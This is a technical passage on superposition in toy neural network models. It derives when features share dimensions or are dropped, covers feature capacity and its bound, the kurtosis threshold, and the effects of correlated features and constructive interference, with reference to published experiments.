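When the two features are equally important, the boundary is p = 1/3. At p = 0.1, for example, dropping feature 2 adds 0.09 to the loss, while sharing adds 0.02. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the boundary falls to about 0.08, because whenever both fire the network also loses feature 1, which matters ten times as much. When feature 2 is much less important than feature 1, the boundary is close to I₂/I₁.

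If the network outputs zero for the dropped feature instead of its mean, dropping it gives a loss of I₂p, and sharing gives a lower loss when p < I₂/(I₁ + I₂). At equal importance, this raises the threshold for p from 1/3 to 1/2. Shi and colleagues analyse this case and note that predicting the mean would do better. Trained networks may still end up outputting zero. Guo and colleagues found that the biases of dropped features typically settled at negative values. The ReLU output is then always zero, so there is no gradient to raise the bias towards the mean. For rare features, the extra loss from outputting zero instead of the mean is negligible, since it is only p² for a yes-or-no feature of importance 1.

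A bias can also improve sharing. In the opposite arrangement, the layer's vector is zero both when neither feature is active and when both are. The best output for a zero vector is therefore the chance that both are active given that either both or neither are:

c = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

A bias of c and a squared length of 1 − c produce this output and still give the right answers when one feature is active. At p = 0.4, c is 0.31, and the loss when equally important features share falls from 0.32 to 0.22, just below the 0.24 from dropping one. With this adjustment, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature for every p below 1/2.

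The kind of value matters too. Suppose each active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model. If both features fire in opposite directions with zero bias, the larger value comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose mean square is 1/6. Sharing then costs (I₁ + I₂)p²/6, and dropping feature 2 costs I₂(p/3 − p²/4). The boundaries compare as follows:

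| Features and arrangement | I₂ = I₁ | I₂ = I₁/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, dropped feature at its mean | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| Yes or no, dropped feature at zero | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| Yes or no, dropped feature at its mean, sharing with adjusted bias | 0.50 | 0.084 |
| Uniform values, dropped feature at its mean | 0.57 | 0.16 |

When the second feature is much less important, the choice of bias hardly moves the boundary, because sharing then lowers the loss only for small p. Graded values still nearly double the boundary.

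### The 2022 phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same decision by training networks with two features and one dimension, using uniform values. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1. They varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 along one axis and the firing probability of both features from 1 to 0.01 along the other. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

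The network either dropped the extra feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it in superposition with the first feature. Superposition appeared only when features were sparse enough, and the boundaries between the three outcomes looked abrupt. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, using the term loosely for a discontinuous change rather than in its technical sense, which applies to infinitely large systems.

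"Toy Models of Superposition" also calculates the loss of three fixed arrangements, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and colours each point by the arrangement with the lowest loss. The resulting map resembles the one from trained models. Its boundaries are abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. In the yes-or-no example with equal importance and zero bias for sharing, sharing the dimension and dropping the second feature both give a loss of 2/9 at p = 1/3. As p rises past this point, the lowest loss is continuous, but its slope changes from 4/3 to 1/3 and the length of the second feature's direction changes from 1 to 0.

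A second pair of diagrams covered three features in two dimensions, again varying the importance of one extra feature. The calculated diagram included four arrangements: the network could drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, put the extra feature opposite one of the others, or put the other two opposite each other and give the extra feature its own dimension.

With yes-or-no features and the simple arrangements above, sharing one dimension with an extra feature ten times as important as the others lowers the loss only if p is below 1/12. In two dimensions, the network can give that feature its own dimension and pair the other two. Pairing them adds 2p² to the loss however important the extra feature is, so the boundary stays at 1/3.

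The calculation left out one arrangement, the triangle with directions 120 degrees apart. For equally important yes-or-no features, a triangle with zero bias gives an error of ½ on each of two active features and loses all three when they are all active. Its expected loss is 1.5p²(1 + p), which is below the 2p² of an opposite pair whenever p is less than 1/3. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.0165 for the triangle and 0.02 for the pair. Elhage and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the paper that the triangle is best for three identical features, so the four-way comparison is a better guide to when superposition begins than to the shape it takes.

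Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without a bias, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He let both lengths vary and replaced the ReLU with an integral over only the inputs that give a positive reading. This gives a closed form for the expected loss for every W.

The exact solution has a regime that none of the three candidates covers. When features fire often and both are important, the best weights are close to w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so both features point the same way. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. The network outputs the average of the two values for both features, which is a reasonable guess if both are usually active. For uniform values and equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions of length 1 give a loss of p²/3, so the confused arrangement has the lower loss when p is above 4/7,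 or about 0.57. This advantage depends on the network having no bias, because a network with a bias can get exactly the same loss by dropping one feature and predicting its mean.

McGrath's result also shows that not every boundary is abrupt. As the features become sparser, the best weights can move smoothly from representing mostly one feature to holding both in opposite directions. This explains the blurry region in the trained diagram where the three outcomes meet. The change between opposite and confused directions does appear to be abrupt. For some combinations of importance and sparsity, the loss has two separate minima, and training may more easily reach the worse one, so a diagram of trained weights can differ from a diagram of the best weights.

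The diagrams also depend on the activation function. In another comment on the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the group had reproduced the diagrams and found they looked quite different with other activation functions.

### The next feature when features are rare

The opposite-directions calculation extends to a layer of any width. Suppose d features already have one orthogonal direction each, so none interferes with another. Guo and colleagues place feature d + 1 opposite feature d. The benefit is the variance of the new feature,

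p × (mean of x²) − p² × (mean of x)²

where the means run over active values. The cost arises only when features d and d + 1 fire together. If they are independent, this happens with probability p². The benefit is therefore of order p and the cost of order p². For yes-or-no features of importance 1 with p = 0.001, the benefit is about 0.001 and the cost is 0.000002, a ratio of 500 to 1. When equally important features are independent and rare, a network with exactly d orthogonal features can always lower its loss by adding another.

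Guo and colleagues get the same result when the extra features' overlaps spread over the whole layer as noise instead of affecting a single partner. With Δ extra features, where Δ is much smaller than d, the feature benefit lowers the loss by order pΔ and the interference raises it by order p²Δ.

The frequency that matters is mostly the partner's. If feature 1 fires with probability p₁ and the new feature with probability p₂, sharing costs (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂ and brings a benefit of I₂p₂(1 − p₂). Dividing by p₂ leaves

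p₁ < I₂(1 − p₂)/(I₁ + I₂)

If the two features are equally important, adding even an extremely rare one in this arrangement lowers the loss only if its partner fires on fewer than half of inputs. Independence also matters, because if the two features always fire together, interference adds (I₁ + I₂)p to the loss, which exceeds the benefit.

We can repeat the argument until every dimension holds an opposite pair. A layer of width 4,096 then has 8,192 features, and each pair adds 2p² to the loss. Any further feature must overlap positively with at least one existing feature, so it causes false readings even when only one feature is active. Unless a bias removes them, these errors occur with probability of order p, the same order as the benefit.

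An experiment by Elhage and colleagues shows how interference can outweigh the benefit of representing a rare feature. They trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature fired on 5% of inputs, the five formed a pentagon. When one feature was made rarer, the others at first moved towards it and left it less space. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs. The benefit of representing the feature had shrunk as it became rarer, but in the pentagon, positive overlaps among the other four still caused errors at the old rate. Dropping the feature let the network remove those errors.

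Activation functions also limit the total benefit. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study a toy model with no bias, in which active values are as likely to be negative as positive and a power zᵐ, such as z³, replaces the ReLU. An inner product in d dimensions raised to the power m equals an ordinary inner product in dᵐ dimensions. The limit for linear networks therefore applies with dᵐ in place of d, so the total benefit is at most of order p·dᵐ, compared with p·d for orthogonal storage. If the active values have a distribution like the Gaussian, the benefit is also at most of order d, however many features there are.

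They prove that a network can achieve a benefit of order p·dᵐ when p is below about 1/dᵐ. With z³ and ten dimensions, the benefit is of order 1,000p instead of 10p for features that fire on fewer than about one input in a thousand. The construction stores dᵐ features, so at such a p, on average, no more than one is active at a time. For more frequent features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. Their numerical tests with 6,000 features at widths 10 and 15 agreed with the theory for small p but did not settle what happens for larger p.

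The order-p² argument breaks down in a crowded layer because the number of interfering pairs grows faster than the number of features. Suppose r yes-or-no features of importance 1 have nearly random directions. An average of rp are active, and each active reading has noise of variance rp/d, which adds up to

rp × rp/d = r²p²/d

The benefit grows only in proportion to r, the number of features. One more feature adds about p to the benefit and 2rp²/d to the interference. Half of that interference is in the new feature's own reading, and half is spread over the readings of all the others. By this estimate, adding a feature stops lowering the loss when rp, the average number of active features, reaches about half the width. The estimate leaves out false readings of absent features, which lower that limit.

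Half of the interference that a new direction adds falls on other features. Guo and colleagues point out that comparing the average error of a represented feature with the error of a dropped one misses this half, and so underestimates the width needed to keep every feature by a factor of two. In their experiments with 10,000 features, networks of every width tested represented more features than their width d, but the narrower ones still dropped some, even though all the features were equally frequent and important.

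## How importance and frequency divide the width among features

Features in the same layer can have very different amounts of room. One may have a dimension to itself while five others crowd into two. A feature's *capacity* is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i, whose term is ‖wᵢ‖⁴. A feature orthogonal to all others therefore has a capacity of 1, and any overlap with another feature lowers it. A dropped feature, whose vector has length zero, counts as having a capacity of 0.

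Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality" and write it as ‖wᵢ‖²/Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by ‖wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ. The name "capacity" comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022). *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* shows that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the share of the variance in the reading wᵢ·h that comes from feature i rather than from interference.

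For directions of length 1, the capacities of some regular arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Sum of squared overlaps with the others | Capacity of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair in one dimension | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle in two dimensions | ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 | 1/1.5 = 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon in two dimensions | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.5 | 1/2.5 = 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron in three dimensions | 3 × 1/9 = 0.33 | 1/1.33 = 3/4 | 3 |

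In each case the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

### Why the capacities sum to at most d

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that no arrangement can exceed that total. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof using the d × d matrix F = WWᵀ.

1. The denominator of Cᵢ is equal to wᵢᵀFwᵢ.
2. The vectors F^½wᵢ and F^(−½)wᵢ have the inner product ‖wᵢ‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the product of their squared lengths, so ‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ).
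3. Dividing by wᵢᵀFwᵢ gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. The right-hand side is called the *leverage score* of feature i.
4. The leverage scores add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the d × d identity matrix, so their sum is d.

If the directions don't span the whole layer, the same argument gives the number of dimensions they do span.

Random directions fall short of the limit. With twice as many features as dimensions, each feature has a capacity of about 1/3 when directions are random, compared with 1/2 in opposite pairs. The shortfall is small in a very crowded layer. For example, 100,000 random directions at width 4096 have a total capacity of about 3,935.

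The leverage score is also a reasonable measure of capacity, and Scherlis and colleagues propose it as an alternative to Cᵢ. It is the share of a feature's variance that the best linear reader can recover, whereas Cᵢ assumes that the reader uses the feature's own direction. For example, two features with nearly parallel directions in a plane each have a Cᵢ of about 1/2 but a leverage score of 1, because separate reading directions could in principle tell them apart. The share hᵢ used by Guo and colleagues is the leverage score after scaling every direction to length 1.

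The total reaches d only if the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality for every feature. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the features then fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and that each group is a tight frame. Within a group,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/λ

where λ is the same for all its members, so longer directions have more capacity. For example, opposite directions of length 1 and ½ in one dimension have λ = 1.25 and capacities of 0.8 and 0.2.

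Ivanov and colleagues tested whether training reaches the limit, but only in toy models. They trained 3,200 of them, each with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and firing probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. The capacities added up to approximately d throughout, falling slightly further below it when features were rare.

In a smaller experiment, the capacities fell much further short of the full width. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, which adds up to only 13 of the 20 dimensions. The analysis counted any feature with a capacity below 0.1 as dropped, which would mean the network had dropped all 160. But the squared lengths of the features' directions averaged 1.40, and the loss was low. Capacity measures how much a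 feature shares its dimensions with others, so one has to check the length of its direction to tell whether the network represents it at all.

### Equal benefit at the margin

Scherlis and colleagues treat the width d as a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features. They assume that extra capacity never raises the loss. They prove that if each feature's share is between 0 and 1 and the shares add up to d, some set of directions gives every feature its share.

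Suppose that giving feature A another hundredth of a dimension would lower the loss by 0.03, and taking it from feature B would raise the loss by 0.02. Moving it from B to A would then lower the loss by 0.01, so the original division wasn't optimal. At the optimum, no such move can lower the loss, so the marginal benefit −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the fall in loss per unit of extra capacity, must be the same for every feature with a fractional share of a dimension. It can be higher for a feature with a whole dimension, because that feature's capacity can't rise any further, and lower for a dropped feature, which has no capacity to give up.

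Equal marginal benefits are necessary for sharing, but they don't guarantee that sharing is best. Suppose two identical features have half a dimension each. If returns diminish, moving capacity from one to the other lowers the marginal benefit of the feature that gains and raises that of the feature that loses, so the even split is stable. If returns increase, the feature that gains benefits more from additional capacity than the other does, and moving capacity to it keeps reducing the loss until it has the whole dimension. With increasing returns, every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

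### The threshold at kurtosis 3

Scherlis and colleagues solved one model completely. Its task is to compute a single number, y = Σvᵢxᵢ², from independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has d neurons that square their inputs, so its output is ‖h‖² plus a bias. Expanding ‖h‖² gives

Σ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ² + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

with the second sum over ordered pairs of different features. The first sum can match the target. The second consists of products that the target doesn't contain, and it is the interference. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

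L = (κ−1)·Σ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2·Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here κ is the *kurtosis* of a feature, the mean of x⁴ divided by the square of the mean of x². A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a much higher kurtosis, which makes failing to represent it more harmful relative to interference.

The coefficient vᵢ serves as the feature's importance, although it doesn't weight the error as I does in the toy model. Dropping a feature adds (κ−1)vᵢ² to the loss, so doubling vᵢ quadruples this increase.

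By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with the others add up to ‖wᵢ‖⁴(1/Cᵢ − 1). The loss is then a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and the marginal benefit of capacity is 2(‖wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ)². Choosing the best length for a given capacity gives

‖wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ = (κ−1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ−3)Cᵢ)

The threshold is κ = 3 because the right-hand side, the marginal benefit of capacity, falls as Cᵢ rises only if κ is greater than 3. Returns then diminish, and features can share dimensions. If κ is less than 3, returns increase, and the d features with the largest coefficients get a dimension each. If κ is exactly 3, the marginal benefit doesn't depend on capacity, so equally important features can divide the width in any way with the same loss.

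When features share, the ratio ‖wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ must be the same for all of them. This common value is the λ of a tight frame, and solving for the capacity gives

Cᵢ = ((κ−1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(κ−3)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to d. A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and none if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(κ−1).

Take a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, each sign equally likely, and 0 otherwise. Both x² and x⁴ equal 1 when it is active, so both have mean p, and the kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p. Scaling the values to give a variance of 1 doesn't change this. Sharing is therefore possible when p is below 1/3. With four such features in two dimensions, the best capacities are:

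| Coefficient vᵢ | p = 0.5 (κ = 2) | p = 0.1 (κ = 10) | p = 0.01 (κ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

At p = 0.5, the third feature gets no width even though it is nearly as important as the second. At p = 0.1, the second and third features share a dimension, and at p = 0.01, the fourth also gets a little width.

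The calculation with two yes-or-no features in one dimension also gave a boundary of 1/3, but the models are different and their boundaries don't agree in general. For example, if active values are uniform, the kurtosis here is 9/(5p) and the boundary is 0.6, while the boundary in the two-feature case is 0.57.

### What the quadratic model leaves out

The kurtosis threshold is specific to this loss. Every interference term contains a product xᵢxⱼ, which is zero unless both features are active. The model therefore has no false readings of absent features, which cause most of the error in a crowded layer. All its features have the same distribution, with a variance of 1. Because the variance is fixed, rarer features take larger values when active (+10 or −10 at p = 0.01), so rarity never makes a feature less worth representing. In the ReLU toy model, by contrast, a rare feature has a small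 variance, and dropping it adds little to the loss.

Scherlis and colleagues compared their model numerically with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Their own model gave similar results when they replaced squaring with ReLU or GELU, with abrupt changes for common features and gradual ones for rare features. In the toy model, capacities stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of importance, and the most important feature didn't always get its own dimension. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen with six features in five dimensions.

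The two models also group features differently. The quadratic model puts all features that share dimensions into one large group, where the capacities can take any values but determine the lengths of the directions. This suits its loss, which favours shorter directions for features with less capacity. The ReLU model has to reproduce each represented feature at about its true size, so it needs lengths near 1 whatever the capacity. Small orthogonal groups allow this because the network can scale each group separately, but the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number.

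### Shapes in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of importance with 20 features in five dimensions. Feature i had importance 0.7ⁱ, so the first feature was almost 900 times as important as the last. All features had the same firing probability. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones orthogonally, as a linear network does at any sparsity. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, initially in opposite pairs, and the most important ones gradually came to share them too. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ behaved similarly.

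This broadly matches the marginal rule. Sharing with another feature does less harm when a feature is less important. As features become rarer, interference falls relative to the benefit, so sharing becomes worthwhile for more important features too.

When all features are equally important and equally frequent, the marginal rule alone doesn't determine how they are arranged. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features in 30 dimensions and calculated the average width per represented feature, d/Σ‖wᵢ‖². Since ‖wᵢ‖ is near 1 for represented features and near 0 for dropped ones, the sum is roughly the number of features represented. As features became rarer, the average stayed near 1 at first, then near 1/2 over a wide range of frequencies. At 1/2, the network represents about 60 features, arranged in pairs that point in opposite directions.

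The capacities of individual features clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which fit eight features into three dimensions. These fractions follow from the sum rule, which gives each feature a capacity of q/m when m equivalent features fill q dimensions.

A group whose features have unequal capacities doesn't produce a single fraction. Five points in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, with an average capacity of 3/5, but no features clustered at that value. The bipyramid consists of a triangle and an opposite pair in orthogonal subspaces, so three of its features have a capacity of 2/3 and two have 1/2. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The single large group in the quadratic model has no such shapes, which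 supports their caution.

The number of features relative to the width also affects when sharing begins. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a network with as many dimensions as features gave each feature its own dimension at every sparsity tested. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features already shared dimensions when each feature fired on 70% of inputs. With four or eight times as many, sharing began when each feature fired on about 40% of inputs.

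### Unequal firing probabilities

In their experiment with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues also made one feature more frequent than the others, and the other four moved away from it. When they made it so rare that the network dropped it, the other four each had a capacity of 1/2, up from 2/5 in the regular pentagon. Gradient descent often settled on a worse arrangement, so they had to train each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

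Guo and colleagues studied unequal frequencies in much larger networks, with 10,000 equally important features. A feature's firing probability is proportional to i^(−ε), where i is its rank by frequency, so a larger ε makes the frequencies more uneven. At ε = 0.2, the most common feature fires about five times as often as the average and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

In the calculated best solution, a feature that is slightly more common than others gets a larger share of the width, hᵢ, and therefore receives less noise. Its bias is closer to zero because there is less interference to filter out, and its direction is slightly shorter because there is less clipping to make up for. A negative bias reduces the output every time the feature is active. This happens often for a common feature, so it is better to reduce the noise with extra width than to filter it with a bias. A strong bias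 seldom does harm for a rare feature, because the feature is almost always absent.

Trained networks with an average of ten active features changed in the predicted directions at every width tested. The changes were unsurprisingly smaller than predicted, because the calculation assumes almost equal frequencies. The loss also fell as frequencies became more uneven while the average number of active features stayed fixed. When a layer was too narrow for all the features, the frequent ones were more likely to be represented.

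In the quadratic model, a feature with more capacity has a longer direction. Guo and colleagues' frequent features have more width but shorter directions, so their advantage must come from the angles between directions. If the directions, scaled to length 1, formed an exact tight frame, every share would be d/n. Unequal shares require some parts of the space to be less crowded than others, and the frequent features lie in the less crowded parts. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which frequent features had small and nearly equal overlaps with one another.

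When feature frequencies differ more steeply, features no longer divide clearly into represented and dropped ones. For ε up to about 1, narrow networks still had one group of features with lengths near 1 and another with lengths near 0. At ε = 2, lengths declined continuously from the most common features to the rarest.

### Importance is not frequency

In these experiments, Scherlis and colleagues varied only importance, among features with the same distribution, and Guo and colleagues varied only frequency, among equally important features. The product of importance and frequency, I × p, is roughly how much the loss increases when the network drops a rare yes-or-no feature, but it doesn't determine how much interference the feature causes.

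Importance multiplies the errors in a feature's own reading. Frequency multiplies the benefit of representing the feature, and it also sets how often the feature disturbs others. Suppose feature A has importance 10 and fires on one input in a thousand, while feature B has importance 1 and fires on one in a hundred. Dropping either adds about 0.01 to the loss. Now let one of them share space with a third feature that has importance 1 and fires on one input in a hundred:

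| Cost of sharing with the third feature | A: important and rare | B: unimportant and common |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of +0.3, no bias | 0.0091 | 0.0018 |
| Opposite directions, no bias | 0.00011 | 0.0002 |

When the overlap is positive, pairing the third feature with A produces about five times as much weighted error as pairing it with B. Nearly all of this error comes from false readings of A when the third feature fires, each of which counts ten times as much as an error in B. A disturbs the third feature on only one input in a thousand, a tenth as often as B does. When the paired features point in opposite directions, errors occur only when both fire. This happens so rarely with A that pairing the third feature with A produces less weighted error than pairing it with B, despite A's importance.

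A bias of −0.3 on A's reader would remove its false readings, and rescaling the output would restore A's value when it fires alone. An important but rare feature therefore needs little width if its reader filters strongly. A common feature interferes more with the features around it, and a bias on its own reader can't prevent that.

Some models of capacity still use a single weight. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) divides a limited supply of neurons among features by the value of making each one cleanly readable, which depends on its frequency, predictiveness and relevance to the task. This simplification is workable for ranking features by benefit. But if the weight were I × p, A and B would be interchangeable, even though the penalty for one is five times the penalty for the other in the first row of the table and about half of it in the second.

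## Features that tend to occur together

Real features are often correlated, but the noise estimates so far assume that they activate independently. A text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so an overlap between the directions for these two features adds to the Christmas reading mostly when that reading should be high anyway.

### Absent and co-active features

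Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between a pair of features. In *alternating* interference, only one feature is active, and the reader must not detect the other. In *simultaneous* interference, both are active, and the reader must recover the correct value of each.

Suppose A and B are yes-or-no features whose directions have length 1 and overlap by 0.3. The reading of A is 0 if neither is active, 0.3 if only B is, 1 if only A is, and 1.3 if both are. If A and B are never active together, any threshold between 0.3 and 1 filters out the interference from B. If they are active together, the interference is harder to remove, because the output should be the same for readings of 1 and 1.3, but a ReLU's output keeps increasing with its input above the threshold.

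Suppose two features each fire with probability p, and both fire together with probability q. Exactly one then fires with probability 2(p − q). If the features are independent, q is p², so alternating interference is of order p, like the feature benefit, and simultaneous interference is of order p². Gurnee and colleagues infer that the harm from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition, although alternating interference also matters in a crowded layer.

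A correlation of r between the two features changes q to

q = p² + r·p(1 − p)

At p = 0.01, independent features fire together on one input in 10,000. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to about one in 200. If the features are mutually exclusive, q is zero and simultaneous interference never happens, although the correlation is only −0.01. The correlation coefficient is therefore nearly the same for rare features whether they exclude each other or are independent. Phrases are an example of exclusion, since one position in a text can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues consider phrase detection unusually well suited to superposition for this reason.

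### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on both kinds of related features. In a correlated set, one random draw decided whether all the features were active or all were absent, and each active feature then got its own random value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time. The networks arranged them as follows:

| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement within each set |
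|---|---|---|
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Opposite directions |
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Right angles |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Nearly orthogonal |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | Side by side |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active. This never happens with anticorrelated features, but correlated features are always active together, so a network can place them at right angles to each other and let each share a dimension with a feature from another set. The network with two sets of ten features stored all 20 in ten dimensions, and an input that activated only one set produced almost no interference.

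Three correlated pairs don't fit at right angles in two dimensions. When the features were rare, the network arranged all six features as a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. When they were more common, it merged pairs. For a merged pair with values a and b, the network stored the shared component (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference (a − b)/√2. No pair merged when features fired on fewer than about 5% of inputs. One pair merged between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three from about 25%. This is probably because different pairs fire together more often as features become more common, and merging leaves fewer directions to interfere with one another.

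Two equally important yes-or-no features in one dimension show when merging is worthwhile. Merging them gives McGrath's "confused feature" arrangement, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2 and the average of the two values as both outputs. The outputs are correct when both features fire or neither does. When only one fires, both outputs are ½, and the two squared errors add up to ½. The expected loss is therefore p − q. Opposite directions with zero bias have a loss of 2q, so merging is better when

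q > p/3

In other words, merging is better when each feature is present on more than a third of the inputs that contain the other. For independent features q/p equals p, which gives the boundary of 1/3 from the earlier comparison of sharing and dropping. At p = 0.01 the losses are:

| Relationship | Both fire (q) | Opposite directions | Merged | One dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
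| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Together half the time | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Together 90% of the time | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |

Merging the features loses the distinction between them. If only one fires, h is 0.71 whichever it is, so even an unrestricted decoder can only guess which. In the last row this happens on just 0.2% of inputs, which is why the average loss is low. On those inputs, a later layer that has to respond to A and not to B would still have no information about which one fired.

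### When overlap lowers the error

Merging is an extreme case of overlap. A smaller overlap can also help, provided that each feature's own direction is too short to give its full value. Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of two features from their averages, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be r. Both directions have squared length s and overlap by a. The reading of feature 1 is then s·x₁ + a·x₂, and its mean squared error is

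(1 − s)² − 2ar(1 − s) + a²

This is a special case of a formula that Shi and colleagues give for linear readers and any pattern of correlations. The first term is the error from the missing signal and the last is the usual cost of interference. The middle term lowers the error if the overlap has the same sign as the correlation. Overlap is better than no overlap as long as its size is below 2(1 − s) times the size of r, and the best overlap is r(1 − s). With s = 0.6 the errors are:

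| Overlap a | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Feature 2 has the same errors, so a suitable overlap improves both readings, an effect called *constructive interference*. The effect disappears when s = 1, because the reading already contains the full signal and any overlap adds a² to the error, however strongly the features are correlated.

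Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features by multiplying their overlap, how often they fire together, and the average product of their values when they do. They call a positive result constructive, but warn that the sign alone doesn't determine whether the error falls. In the table, an overlap of 0.6 at r = 0.5 is constructive in their sense but raises the error from 0.16 to 0.28. They also show that sparse autoencoders tend to make features that fire together orthogonal if they use the same unit-length directions to read and write features and have no bias. This agrees with the case s = 1. Relaxing those restrictions allows constructive overlaps to remain.

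The limiting case is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the orthogonal axes along which data varies most. For the two features here, the axes are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. A linear network with one dimension keeps the sum, which makes both s and a equal to ½. The total error is 1 − r, the variance of the discarded difference. If the features are perfectly correlated, the error is zero, and half of each reading comes from its own feature and half from the other.

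With n features, the best linear network keeps the top d principal components. In the case mentioned earlier, where the features vary together in at most d independent ways, Prieto and colleagues show that the interference in the reading of feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

This is exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction fails to supply, so none of the interference is noise.

### An autoencoder trained on word co-occurrence

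Prieto and colleagues tested whether networks with a ReLU also use constructive interference. They removed common function words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as features. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature was 1 if its word appeared in the sample and 0 otherwise. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million samples and held out another 180,000 for testing. The features are known exactly, as in artificial data, but their correlations come from real text.

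A smaller experiment isolated the effect of width. Twelve artificial features stood for the months, and each sample favoured months near a random point in the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove negative interference. With twelve, every month had its own orthogonal direction. A tight bottleneck therefore favours constructive interference, because it leaves too little room to separate the features.

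Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, has a similar effect. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every represented feature, or about 10,000 in total if the network represents every word. The squared lengths in the PCA solution add up to only d. Real text doesn't fit exactly into d components, so some harmful interference remains, which a network can suppress with its ReLU and biases.

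In the networks trained on text, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at width 200. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but returned with weight decay. At width 1,000, the months lay in a circle that matched how often they appeared together. No two months were orthogonal, but a linear reader still explained 98% of their variance (R² = 0.98).

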